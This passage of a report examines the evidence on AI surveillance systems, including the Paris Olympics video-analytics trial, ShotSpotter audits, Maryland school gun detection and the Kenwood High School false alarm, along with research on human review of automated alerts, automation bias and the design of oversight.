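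An independent committee chaired by Christian Vigouroux evaluated the trial and found that performance varied widely with the task, site and camera position. The software was better at detecting people in prohibited areas than abandoned luggage. At the railway company SNCF, it raised 270 alerts for abandoned objects, of which about 62% were false and staff judged only 21 relevant. The remaining 80 or so were neither false nor relevant, perhaps because they were for real bags whose owners were standing nearby. The detector's precision was therefore 38% when every alert for a real object is counted as correct, but 8% when only the alerts staff judged relevant are counted.

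The Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, judged the results too limited and patchy to justify either keeping the system or dropping it, although the police and transport operators who had used it unanimously welcomed it. Its full report notes that the trials were short, covered very few products, and took place when unusually many officers were on the streets. Those officers would have noticed many events without the software. Dumortier (2026), a legal adviser to France's human rights commission, writes that both the committee and the parliamentarians found that the system had not contributed significantly to security at the Games. In the Assemblée nationale's *2e séance du 2 février 2026* (2026), about a year and a half after the Games, a deputy still cited uncertain results for crowd movements.

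A report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, called the software interesting and supported extending its use because the results were not yet clear enough for a verdict. Parliament added an extension to a transport security bill, but the Constitutional Council struck it out in April 2025 as unrelated to the rest of the bill, according to the campaign group La Quadrature du Net (2025). The bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics then set the end date at 31 December 2027. *Amendement N° CL45* (Guitton, Bordes and colleagues, 2025) sought to make that date a year earlier but failed.

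In 2026 the government proposed to the Assemblée nationale that the experiment run until the end of 2030. The proposal was part of a public-order bill whose Article 19 would also widen the experiment's scope, according to the Sénat's *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates aux phénomènes troublant* (2026). Opposition members of the Assemblée nationale wanted to keep the 2027 end date, arguing that no evaluation had convincingly shown that the technology works. Extending the experiment will help settle that question only if someone stages events to measure how many the system misses and records what every alert turned out to be.

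### Gunshot detection in Chicago and New York

Cities have audited outdoor gunshot detection more thoroughly than most other surveillance technology. ShotSpotter, the main American system, uses networks of microphones to locate loud bangs. Software classifies each sound, and company employees listen to the recording before they alert the police.

Chicago's inspector general examined 50,176 ShotSpotter alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police records showed evidence of a gun crime for 4,556 of them, or 9.1%. New York City's comptroller, the city's chief financial auditor, published similar results in June 2024. Officers responded to 940 alerts in June 2023:

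| What officers established | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Could not confirm a shooting | 771 | 82% |
| Established that there was no shooting | 47 | 5% |

Some of the 87% of New York alerts that officers couldn't confirm or found to be baseless may have been real gunfire. ShotSpotter's maker fairly argues that someone can fire into the air and leave before the police arrive, and that a revolver doesn't eject cartridge cases. The system's precision in that month lies somewhere between 13% and 95%, which is too wide a range to show whether it is good or bad. The time officers spent on the unconfirmed and baseless alerts is more certain, at about 427 hours, or about half an hour for each one.

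Human review before the alert can't resolve this. The company's employees hear the same recording as the software, so they may recognise a firework that it mistook for a shot, but they can't see the street. Roseville's dispatchers, by contrast, had a photograph that showed whether the software had misread the plate. Review would help much less when an agent asks a person to approve its reading of an ambiguous bang, unless the person could also see camera footage or talk to a witness by phone.

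### Weapon detection in Maryland's schools

School systems have little independent evidence to help them decide whether to buy such products. Maryland's legislature ordered a two-year study, and the Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) covers its first year. All 24 of the state's school districts answered a survey and took part in interviews. Fifteen used nothing beyond handheld metal detectors. Four used AI to search camera footage for visible guns, and another six were considering it. In Baltimore County, one of the 24 districts, a false gun alert at Kenwood High School brought armed police to a student in October 2025.

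The center states that none of the systems can identify a weapon with 100% accuracy and that a person has to verify every alert, but it gives no error rates. State law protects information about individual districts, so parents can't use the study to find out how often the cameras at their child's school raise false alarms.

Districts named staffing as the largest and often prohibitive running cost. Walk-through detectors need the most staff, with two to four employees at each entrance when pupils arrive. For camera systems, one new post can cost far more than the licences. One district put the average cost of a full-time employee at $82,000, while licences for 40 cameras would cost at most $12,000 a year at the reported prices of $100 to $300 per camera. Most districts with camera systems avoid new posts by sending each alert to several existing security staff in case one is busy. Some vendors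 will verify alerts for an extra fee. One district reported paying $2,000 to $5,000 a year for licences and subscriptions, depending on the scale and the monitoring included.

At that price, a vendor's reviewer must be monitoring many schools at once. The center warns that giving this work to employees with other duties can make them less vigilant and more prone to error, so the cheapest forms of verification may also be the weakest.

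In its second year, the study was to gather formal evaluations of accuracy and bias. The final report was due on 1 December 2026, according to the Maryland State Archives' *Maryland Center for School Safety*.

### Evidence that the systems help

The main evidence offered for these systems is counts of successes. In two months, Los Angeles police recovered 337 stolen cars after alerts from their in-car cameras and arrested 74 people. London's police made 962 arrests in a year with live face recognition. In Roseville, an alert led officers to a suspect outside a shop who had just stolen from it. Roseville police search their stored plate records by hand far more often than they respond to alerts, and say these searches have helped to find suspects in attempted homicides and armed robberies. The 71% misread rate doesn't apply to those searches.

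These successes are real, but the police would have found some of the cars and suspects anyway, and a count of arrests can't show how many. In 2024, Flock claimed that its technology helped solve about 10% of reported crime in the United States. One of the academics who had overseen the study behind this claim later said the police data were too varied and incomplete for meaningful statistical analysis.

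Weapon detectors have also found guns. The system in Nashville's schools had detected at least six by March 2026, according to the security trade press article *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026). Finding even one gun may prevent a death, which could justify many false alarms if the response to them is mild. But the system missed the gun used in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in January 2025, because of where the gunman was in relation to the cameras. People know about that miss because he fired, but no count would include a pupil who carried a gun past the cameras and took it home again.

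Seven Maryland districts said that weapon detection had made their schools safer, and some comments described a "huge deterrent effect". If pupils leave weapons at home because of the detectors, counts of alerts will not capture that benefit. But the center also cites national research on metal detectors, not AI cameras, that found no consistent reduction in threats, fights or victimisation.

Stronger evidence comes from comparing places with and without a system. The criminologist Eric Piza and colleagues did this for ShotSpotter in Kansas City. Police collected more ballistic evidence and recovered more guns in the area with sensors, but the number of people shot did not fall. The result was more favourable in the New Zealand supermarkets, where an evaluator hired by the company compared the trial stores with others that had no face recognition and estimated that the technology had reduced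 serious harmful behaviour by 16%. That estimate includes the effects of the warning signs at the door and the employees trained to check matches, so a store that bought only the software might not see the same reduction.

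## Investigations of false alarms that led to armed stops

Investigations of single incidents can show how a false alarm led to police pointing guns at teenagers, which audits that count false alarms rarely explain. Investigators reconstruct who saw the alert, when they saw it and what they did next. They can't establish how often false alarms lead to armed stops, because officials mostly investigate incidents that end badly or attract reporters, rather than false alarms that a head teacher ignored.

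### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

The best-documented case took place at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, on 20 October 2025. The school's cameras feed Omnilert Gun Detect, a system that looks for guns in the footage and alerts people. It is a detector, not a language-model agent, and can't call the police itself.

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) explains what should happen after an alert. Trained safety staff in the district's central office look at the image and either validate the alert and call the police, or cancel it, in which case nobody takes further action. Principals and other staff get the same notifications, but only "for awareness purposes".

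That evening, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside the school with three friends after football practice, holding a bag of Doritos, a brand of crisps. The district gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a school safety specialist from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer (a police officer assigned to the school), who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
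| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Allen had no weapon. He told the television station WMAR that about eight police cars pulled up and that officers pointed guns at him, made him kneel and handcuffed him (*State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*).

At Kenwood, three people reviewed the image, saw that the alert was wrong and cancelled it within about two minutes. One of them belonged to the same police department that sent armed officers 17 minutes later. The department sent them because the principal had passed on the alert without the cancellation.

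The message also changed from a request for someone to check an image into a report of a suspicious person with a weapon by the time an officer arrived. The report left out that a camera had flagged a possible gun and that three people had since ruled it out, which would have given the officer good reason to keep his own gun holstered.

### What the inspector general found

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after complaints that the district's system was ineffective and singled out disadvantaged students and students of colour. The office sent its findings to the district in November 2025, and The Baltimore Banner, a local news organisation, described them in detail.

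The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the picture. Investigators found that zooming in on the student's hand on a phone could cause someone to overlook the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal reported watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and speaking to the police before noticing the cancellation message. By then, officers had cleared the school grounds.

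When any system sends a correction as a separate message, the first message stays on the phone with its alarming picture, and a reader can open it without seeing the correction. If the alert itself had changed to "cancelled" at 7:06, the principal would have seen the correction on opening it. The inspector general recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of relying on text messages, so that everyone views alerts in the same format.

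Fifteen people received the Kenwood notification, five from the school system and ten from the police. If the three reviewers were among them, 12 others could have acted on the alert after its cancellation. If each of those 12 had a 2% chance of overlooking the cancellation and raising the alarm, the chance that at least one would do so is about 22% (1 − 0.98^12). The inspector general advised the district to reconsider how many people receive alerts. However, sending them to fewer people could exclude a principal who knows the building and might recognise a real gun that the reviewers had dismissed.

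Training was also weak. Officials told the investigators that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but could not produce attendance records. The investigators found that the district had held only a few meetings about the system and had given no one individual training. They recommended training school executives and the police twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all its administrators in November.

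The principal may not have broken any rule that anyone had explained. An early Banner article, reposted by the police union FOP Lodge 4, said the principal had "followed protocol" by alerting the resource officer. Six days later, the district announced that administrators with concerns should contact the central office. If the procedure was hard to describe correctly just after the incident, the principal may not have known it at 7:17 that Monday evening.

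### Thousands of alerts

The inspector general also found that Omnilert had sent staff thousands of alerts since the district bought it in 2023, and that fewer than 1% required contacting the police.

A detector can produce such a figure and still raise few false alarms per camera. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras, while the district puts the number at just over 7,000. With 5,000 alerts, each camera would have raised one every two to four years on average. But guns in schools are so rare that alerts even at this rate would greatly outnumber them, as in the car park example.

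The central office and the school principals who received the alerts would also have had very different amounts of practice. With 5,000 alerts in two years, the central office would have reviewed about seven a day. A typical principal in a district of about 165 schools would have seen around 30 over the whole period, too few to develop much sense of what a false one looks like. At Kenwood, the more practiced central office cancelled the alert, but the principal reported it.

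The students who later sued the district described the same figure as a false-positive rate of more than 99%, according to *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of Guardian reporting. But the figure measures the share of alerts that needed police, which can differ from the share that were correct. An alert on an officer's holstered pistol is correct but needs no police response. Reviewers may also validate an alert and send officers who then find nothing. The system's precision could therefore be higher or lower than 1%. Calculating it would require the district to publish what each alert turned out to show.

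### Disputes about the detector

People who examined the incident disagree about what the software reacted to. An Omnilert spokesperson said the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun. The inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of the student's moving hand. The student was holding an unidentified item near his hip or pocket, and it stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. Allen, who said police had shown him the image, told The Baltimore Banner, "It looked like a bag of chips."

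These accounts may all be partly true, since a shiny object held at a certain angle can resemble a pistol in a small, dim picture. If poor lighting caused the false alarm, the school could install a better lamp to prevent a repeat. But if the software reacts to how people hold things, a phone or an umbrella could trigger another false alarm at any school in the district. Omnilert declined to release the image, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders can't judge for themselves. The company could test both explanations by filming volunteers who hold different objects in the same way, in good light and bad.

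The district and Omnilert both said that the technology had worked as intended. That is defensible if it was meant to flag anything that might be a gun and let a person decide. A detector set to miss as few guns as possible will sometimes flag crisps, and the reviewers did cancel the alert. But the claim of success leaves out everything that happened after 7:06. Parents were relying on the whole arrangement, including the text messages and the resource officer, and it sent armed police to a student who had done nothing wrong.

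Allen, who is Black, was sitting with three Black teammates, and the incident drew complaints about race. The inspector general concluded that Omnilert "did not show any bias", because the software considers neither race nor gender and focuses only on a moving object. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that race played a part and is sceptical of how well the technology works on people with dark skin.

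The inspector general's reason doesn't rule out racial bias, because software can make more errors with one group than another even without data on anyone's race. For example, it might distinguish a dark object from a dark hand less reliably than from a pale one. It is unknown whether Omnilert does this, and a single false alert isn't enough to show it. Davis also asked whether the principal would have reported the alert if the boys had been white. Testing the software can't answer that question, because it concerns the principal's judgement.

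### The lawsuit

On 17 November 2026, the four students sued Omnilert, Baltimore County, its school board, and individual school and police officials. They filed in the county's circuit court, which has not yet ruled on their claims. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, an advocacy group, represents them. Their complaint alleges several steps that are not in the official timeline.

According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, the complaint alleges that Omnilert's own reviewers looked at the image, missed the error and forwarded the alert. If so, two groups of people examined the same image and reached opposite conclusions within minutes. The company's review would also have made the alert more persuasive, since anyone who knew about it could assume that a person had already confirmed the gun.

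The alert also gave a 90% probability that there was a gun, according to *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, 2026). That number is probably the detector's score rather than the chance that the alert was correct, but a principal could easily have confused the two. Fewer than 1% of alerts have needed police, so a score of 90% could mean a 90% chance of being correct only if nearly all the other alerts had scored much lower. A message such as "fewer than 1 in 100 alerts have needed police" would give a principal a better idea of the risk, although it might make them too slow to react to a real gun.

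The complaint also alleges that the principal took a screenshot of the alert more than ten minutes after it was cancelled and sent it to the resource officer, who forwarded it to the police. This would explain how even people trying to be careful could have missed the cancellation, since software that marks its own alert as cancelled can't update a screenshot on somebody else's phone.

*School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) recounts the stop as the complaint describes it. At least six police cars arrived, and eight officers ran towards the students, several with their guns drawn. They handcuffed all four students and searched them and their backpacks, although the alert concerned an object in one student's hand. One officer said, "It's the Omnilert." Another thanked the students for not running away and said that doing so "would have been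 a real problem".

Given the remark about Omnilert, the court may have to decide whether the officers knew before they drew their guns that the report came from software. If they did, they treated an unconfirmed alert as enough evidence for an armed stop. If they learned it only afterwards, the larger failure was in how the school and the precinct had described the call. Soon after the incident, the county police said that officers had responded "appropriately and proportionally" to the information they had been given. That defence is stronger if nobody told the officers where the report came from, but it shifts responsibility to whoever left that out.

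The students want damages and an order barring the use of Omnilert or similar systems until the schools have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. These demands for better procedures largely match the inspector general's recommendations. Omnilert said it was reviewing the lawsuit and was "truly sorry" for the fear the students and their families had experienced. The district declined to comment on pending litigation.

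### Parkville, Lexington and Plymouth

In other false alarms, the errors occurred at different stages. The table includes the case of the journalist in Plymouth, Minnesota, whom police detained in June 2026 because his car matched an incomplete record.

| Case | Did the system read the scene correctly? | Main failure after that |
|---|---|---|
| Kenwood | No, it took a bag of crisps for a gun | The police never got the cancellation |
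| Parkville | Apparently not, since police found no weapon | Unknown |
| Plymouth | Yes, it read the plate | The stolen-plate record lacked two digits |
| Lexington | Yes, it found a similar truck | Police sent armed officers on a weak lead |

On 7 November 2025, less than three weeks after the Kenwood stop, an Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School, also in Baltimore County. Staff moved students out of the way while officers searched the premises. The officers found no weapon, and the students returned to their activities, according to Hoodline's *False Alarm at Parkville High School Questions AI Security* (2025), which relied on reporting by TV station WBAL. The article doesn't mention officers pointing guns at anyone.

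The alert at Parkville came two days after a meeting at which the district had updated staff on safety. Without an official account of what the camera flagged and who called the police, outsiders can't tell whether the retraining failed or the procedure worked as planned. If the reviewers couldn't tell whether an object was a gun, they were right to validate the alert, and a search that interrupts an afternoon is a much milder response than handcuffing four teenagers. If they had cancelled the alert and somebody called the police anyway, the same thing happened at Parkville as at Kenwood.

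At 4 a.m. one Saturday in September 2026, police in Lexington, Kentucky, surrounded a couple's home with guns drawn and floodlights shining through the windows. They were looking for the driver in a road-rage assault. The victim hadn't seen the number plate clearly but was fairly sure of the vehicle's make, model and colour. Police searched the records of Flock's plate-reading cameras for that description and found a truck belonging to Will Penn, who had an alibi. An officer told the couple that the vehicle police wanted was "nearly identical to yours". Wilkins (2026) describes the case in *Innocent Couple Confused When Armed Cops Surround Their Home*, drawing on a report by the local station LEX18.

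That was probably true, which is why the search result was such weak evidence. Unlike a number plate, a make, model and colour can match many trucks. Suppose cameras near the assault had recorded 50 such trucks that night, one of which was the attacker's. Each truck would have a 2% chance of being the right one, and visiting every owner with guns drawn would frighten 49 innocent households. By the rule in the first section, an armed visit would be justified only if confronting the right driver prevented at least 49 times as much harm as confronting an innocent one caused.

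The police may have had other evidence linking Penn's truck to the assault, such as its location shortly before, which would raise the odds that it was the right vehicle. They could also have looked for more evidence before waking the couple, for example by checking whether the cameras had recorded the truck somewhere else at the time. Camera searches can still be useful, as Roseville's police say theirs have been, but detectives have to treat the results as a list of vehicles to check.

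### Checks that would have stopped the officers

The Lawyers' Committee wants cancellations to enter the police dispatch system automatically, and wants dispatchers to verify an alert's status before they send anyone. This would probably have prevented the armed stop at Kenwood, where the first officer arrived six minutes after the principal's report, enough time for a dispatcher to see the cancellation and radio the cars. The inspector general had found that the school district loses control of notifications once the police are involved. A shared record would let the district correct a mistake even after the precinct had taken the call.

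Checking for a cancellation would not have helped in Plymouth or Lexington, because nobody had issued one. The officer in Plymouth needed the complete plate number from the stolen-vehicle report. In Lexington, the police needed a reason to believe that this truck, rather than a similar one, had been at the scene.

The Lawyers' Committee also recommends telling officers that a call began with an AI alert. This could help in more cases, depending on how officers react. An officer who has attended several false alarms might approach more calmly, or might be too relaxed when a student really has a gun. It would also help to tell officers whether a reviewer has since confirmed the alert, for instance "camera alert, possible handgun, reviewer could not confirm".

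An agent that could call the police itself would avoid the slow chain of texts and phone calls, but people would lose the time that chain gives them to catch a mistake. If such an agent had called at 7:04, the officers might have been on their way before the reviewers finished at 7:06. The agent would need either to wait for the review, which could delay the response to a real shooting by up to two minutes, or to call at once and have a reliable way to recall the officers.

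## Experiments and rules on human review and override

Having a person review an agent's decisions before it acts is worth the delay only if the reviewer catches many of its mistakes. In the first section's invented example, the detector at its middle threshold reports 9 of the day's 10 weapons and raises about 1,000 false alarms. Suppose a reviewer checks every alert and accepts 90% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. The reviewer then passes on about 8 weapons and 50 false alarms, so the guards get 58 reports a day instead of 1,009, and precision rises from about 0.9% to 14%.

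Reviewing the alerts at 30 seconds each takes more than eight hours of her day. She also rejects about one real weapon, and she can't find the tenth because the detector didn't flag it.

Much of the benefit disappears if the reviewer tends to agree with the machine. The table is based on the assumption that she accepts some alerts without really checking them and judges the rest as before.

| Alerts accepted unchecked | Weapons passed on | False alarms passed on | Precision |
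|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1 | 50 | 13.9% |
| 10% | 8.2 | 145 | 5.3% |
| 30% | 8.4 | 335 | 2.4% |
| 50% | 8.6 | 525 | 1.6% |
| All | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

If a reviewer approves one alert in ten without checking it, nearly three times as many false alarms reach the guards. Slightly more alerts about real weapons also reach them, so a manager who counted only weapons found would rate this reviewer above one who checked every alert.

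### Agreeing with the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Complacency is the related failure to keep watching a machine that usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on both. Complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention, as they do for a guard who also answers the phone. Both experts and beginners are susceptible, and training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

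Researchers often study human review with face matching, in which people decide whether two photographs show the same person. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, labelled each pair on screen as the same person, different people or unresolved. In all three experiments, people were less accurate when the label was wrong. People seem to rely more on the machine when pictures are harder to judge. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found this for faces partly hidden by masks, and the same may be true of a blurred object in a car park.

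Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, measured how much advice from a simulated face recognition system helps and harms people's answers. They showed 78 pairs of faces to 129 people for two, five or ten seconds per pair. Participants answered, saw the system's answer, and then gave a final answer. They knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

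People's accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9% after they saw the system's advice. The published counts show that they switched from a wrong answer to a right one 1,513 times and from a right answer to a wrong one 138 times, a ratio of about 11 to 1. When the system was wrong, people who had been guessing switched to its answer 33% of the time, compared with 7% for people who had been certain.

However, the participants failed as a check on the system. They overruled many of its correct answers and missed many of its errors. If they had accepted every answer it gave, they would have scored 92.3%. The participants were members of the public without special training, and they could no longer see the photographs when they answered. Trained staff who can look at the photographs while deciding might do better.

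The pattern held in a more realistic test. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, gave people the actual output of a system that was right every time, on a set in which only 10% of the pairs showed different people. Nobody matched the system's accuracy. People were equally accurate whether they saw a similarity score or only a yes or no, but the yes or no made them more likely to say "match" and overconfident about difficult pairs. A camera system that reports "handgun" without a score may therefore make its reviewers overconfident too.

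### Rare targets and repeated false alarms

Reviewers of weapon alerts are tempted to dismiss them, because nearly every alert is false. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets in simulated baggage X-rays. When the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more when targets are rare.

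In a search game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

In the example above, weapons make up 0.9% of the alerts. If their rarity raised the reviewer's miss rate from 10% to 40%, she would confirm about 5 of the 9 weapons the detector flagged, so the two together would catch about half of the day's ten. The true effect may be smaller because an alert shows her where to look, but she would still expect the marked object to be another phone.

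Frequent false alarms can also make operators trust the alarms less, respond later or stop responding, as *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* compared two groups of 15 people caring for monitored patients. The group whose alarm limits fitted the patients' conditions had fewer alarms and answered a larger share of them.

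Frequent false alarms don't always make people less likely to respond to warnings. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people watching road scenes ignored the warnings whether these were mostly right or often wrong, and some earlier driving studies had also found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates. A security company that halves its false alarms would therefore have to measure whether its guards take the remaining alarms more seriously.

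### Supervisors of a customer-service agent

Most of the research uses laboratory tasks like these. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real work. The best field evidence on customer service is the Alibaba trial, where chats were typed, so workers could see everything the agent had written. No comparable experiment exists for camera operators.

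Wang and colleagues sorted 11,069 of the agent's chats by how an employee came to take over, and compared each with a similar chat that an employee had handled from the start.

| How the worker took over | Chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flagged a problem beyond the agent | 4,879 | +19% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software flagged a frustrated customer | 954 | +41% | +6 points | −0.93 |
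| Worker stepped in before the software | 1,362 | +10% | −3 points, uncertain | −0.52 |
| No takeover | 3,874 | −65% | No clear change | −0.86 |

The software's warnings about frustration tended to come late in a chat, while workers who stepped in on their own did so early and got better results. Wang and colleagues conclude that early intervention keeps a chat recoverable, so workers still think it's worth their effort. That is plausible, but the company didn't assign the timing at random. Customers who became frustrated may have had harder problems from the start, and matching on the chat's recorded features can't fully correct for this.

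Supervisors also depended heavily on the monitoring software, which triggered 81% of the takeovers. The average worker in the trial had about three chats open at once, which left little time to notice a polite chat going wrong. Pay for chats eligible for the agent depended on volume, while pay for other chats also depended on quality, so workers had little financial reason to step in when a customer was angry.

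### Approval, interruption and later review

A person can control an agent by approving an action beforehand, stopping it midway or reviewing it afterwards. Each requires enough time, the right information and the authority to decide. Fox Rothschild's *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025) summarises similar conditions from *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. It adds that operators should be able to override a system without fear of repercussions. For example, a guard who expects to lose her job for missing one gun, but not for making fifty needless police calls, will approve every alert.

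When a person must approve an action beforehand, the agent waits, as in Roseville's number-plate checks. The 1,009 alerts in the example would arrive every 86 seconds on average, but they will bunch up when a school day ends and hundreds of pupils pass the cameras. The designers therefore have to choose what happens if nobody answers. If the agent acts anyway, the approval step fails when the reviewer is busiest. The reviewer also needs a few seconds of video from before and after the alert, since a single frame may show only what the detector misidentified. Rejecting an alert is enough only if nobody else has received it, and at Kenwood the principal had received it.

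A person has much less time to stop an action that is already under way. Verkada's loudspeaker starts about three seconds after a camera detects someone, and a phone agent can save an address before the caller has finished objecting. An operator needs to see which steps the agent has completed to use a stop button well. The stop also has to reach every person and program the agent has already contacted, because switching off a siren doesn't recall police who are on their way.

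Later review suits actions that a company can undo. An auditor has time to compare the recording of a call with the saved address, and a bank that holds new cards overnight can correct the record before it posts them. The auditor needs the authority to reverse the change and refund any costs. The correction also has to reach everyone who received the wrong address, including the card printer and any other company. Review after an armed stop can help prevent another, but it can't undo the harm to the person who was handcuffed.

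### When to hand over a call, and with what

An agent shouldn't be the only judge of when it needs help. According to Fox Rothschild's *12 myths about automated decision making systems per the EDPS* (2025), the EDPS considers it a myth that automated systems reliably hand over control in unusual situations, because most can't judge their own limits. Simple external triggers are safer. The phone software can transfer a call when the caller asks for a person, when the same database request fails twice, or when the caller has twice said that the agent read her address back incorrectly. The Alibaba results suggest transferring the call before the caller loses patience.

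Companies can easily measure the wrong thing when they track handoffs to humans. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a live test of a redesigned customer assistant. The share of its replies that offered to connect the customer to a human fell from 9.6% to 2.5%, and the share that routed customers who had asked for a human fell from 5.6% to 3.1%. The rate of actual handoffs fell only slightly, from 8.6% to 8.2%. That stability is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the customers who most needed a person reached one.

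The employee who takes the call needs to know what has happened so far. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends passing on five things:

- the original request, word for word
- what the agent has done, and what it tried without success
- the reason for the handoff, with evidence
- the saved state of the task, so that nobody has to start again
- suggested next steps, clearly labelled as suggestions

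According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), Microsoft's Copilot Studio sends the employee the conversation history and relevant variables, and Intercom's Fin can add an AI-written summary. None of the documentation describes a test of whether the employee has understood this information.

A summary can also carry the agent's error forward. If it reads "customer has moved to 50 Alder Court", the employee has no reason to doubt the number, and the face-matching experiments suggest that many employees would accept the error. For names, addresses and amounts, the handoff should include a short recording of the caller saying them, and the employee should ask the caller to repeat anything the agent has not yet confirmed. Asking again takes perhaps ten seconds and annoys callers who have already repeated themselves, so it makes sense for a change of address but not for a question about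 opening hours.

### Tests of remedies

One proposed remedy for automation bias is to have reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer. All of Hua and colleagues' participants did this and still gave up 138 correct answers. Since no group saw the machine's answer first, the experiment can't show whether deciding first made this less common. Hua and colleagues cite earlier research in which a formula combined the independent judgements of person and machine and was more accurate than either alone. This works because neither can sway the other, but it requires the person to judge every case without the machine's help.

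A second reviewer could remove most of the remaining false alarms by judging the alerts independently. In the example, the first reviewer passes on 50 false alarms and 8 weapons. If a second reviewer with the same error rates judged these 58 alerts independently, about 2.5 false alarms and 7.3 weapons would remain, for a precision of about 74%. If she saw the first verdict and accepted it without question half the time, about 26 false alarms would remain and precision would be 23%.

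The worse figure is likely when reviewers see each other's answers. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested 376 volunteers and found that an earlier decision swayed them whether it supposedly came from a person or a computer. Even reviewers who work separately may share errors, because they look at the same ambiguous picture. Chen and Howe note that when one searcher misses a rare target, the other often does too. Studies disagree on whether adding a second searcher reduces these misses at all.

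Planted test cases make targets less rare for the reviewer. Airports already insert images of fake guns and explosives into X-rays of bags and tell screeners at once when they find one. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea on 102 students who looked for a letter T among Ls. A T was present in 10% of the 250 real displays. When the researchers added 50 test displays that all contained a T and gave feedback on them, participants found more of the real Ts and raised hardly any false alarms.

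The benefit was largely limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. When participants had to look for both Ts and Os, planting mostly one letter was much less helpful for finding the other. A school that planted only pictures of pistols might therefore make its reviewers better at spotting pistols but not rifles or knives.

Chen and Howe got a less favourable result when they compared planted cases with the Australian practice of having two people screen each breast X-ray. Their planted cases raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%, with roughly the same workload as double screening. With spots that looked somewhat like tumours, people found more targets but also raised more false alarms. Planting made them more willing to report something, but not clearly better at telling tumours from harmless spots. Only 14 people did the initial screening, so Chen and Howe could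 have missed a modest improvement.

Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on what happens after the review. To raise the share of true alerts from 0.9% to 10%, the security company in the example would have to plant about 100 weapon alerts a day, which would increase the reviewer's work by a tenth. The company could also use the planted alerts to estimate her miss rate. If that rate is 10%, one day of planted alerts would be enough to estimate it to within about six percentage points. But a test that sent armed officers to a school would be worse than the problem it was meant to solve, so the software must withdraw each planted alert as soon as she accepts it, and no principal or police officer may receive a copy.

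### Acting without review

The case for letting an agent act alone is strong in emergencies, when every minute of delay may make things worse for someone who is bleeding from a gunshot wound or lying on the floor after a fall. Human reviewers also make mistakes, and in Hua and colleagues' experiment the system would have done better without reviewers.

The first section's rule, which weighs the harm prevented (*M*) against the harm done (*F*) given the chance that an alert is correct (*p*), can include the cost of waiting. Suppose that waiting for review halves the harm prevented, and that the reviewer accepts 90% of true alerts and 5% of false ones. Acting at once is then better if

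*p* × *M* × (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) > (1 − *p*) × *F* × (1 − 0.05)

If *p* is 0.9%, *M* must be at least 192 times *F*. If half of the alerts were correct, *M* would only need to be 1.7 times *F*, so the case for skipping review gets stronger as detectors improve.

For a fall detector that asks "Are you okay?", *F* is close to zero, so there is no reason to wait for a reviewer. The decision is harder when an alarm sends armed police. Preventing a school shooting might well be worth 192 needless police visits if each of them ended calmly. But *M* is an average over all real weapons, including a security officer's holstered pistol, and most of them are not about to be used to kill anyone. A needless visit may also end with police shooting a frightened teenager.

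Much therefore depends on how far people can reverse what the agent does. An agent can immediately take reversible steps, such as turning a camera for a better view and alerting a nearby guard, while a reviewer decides whether to call the police. A phone agent can mark an address as pending until the customer confirms it by text message. Some steps only look reversible. A school's doors can be unlocked in a second, but locking them even that briefly may trap pupils in a corridor with an attacker.

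### European rules on oversight

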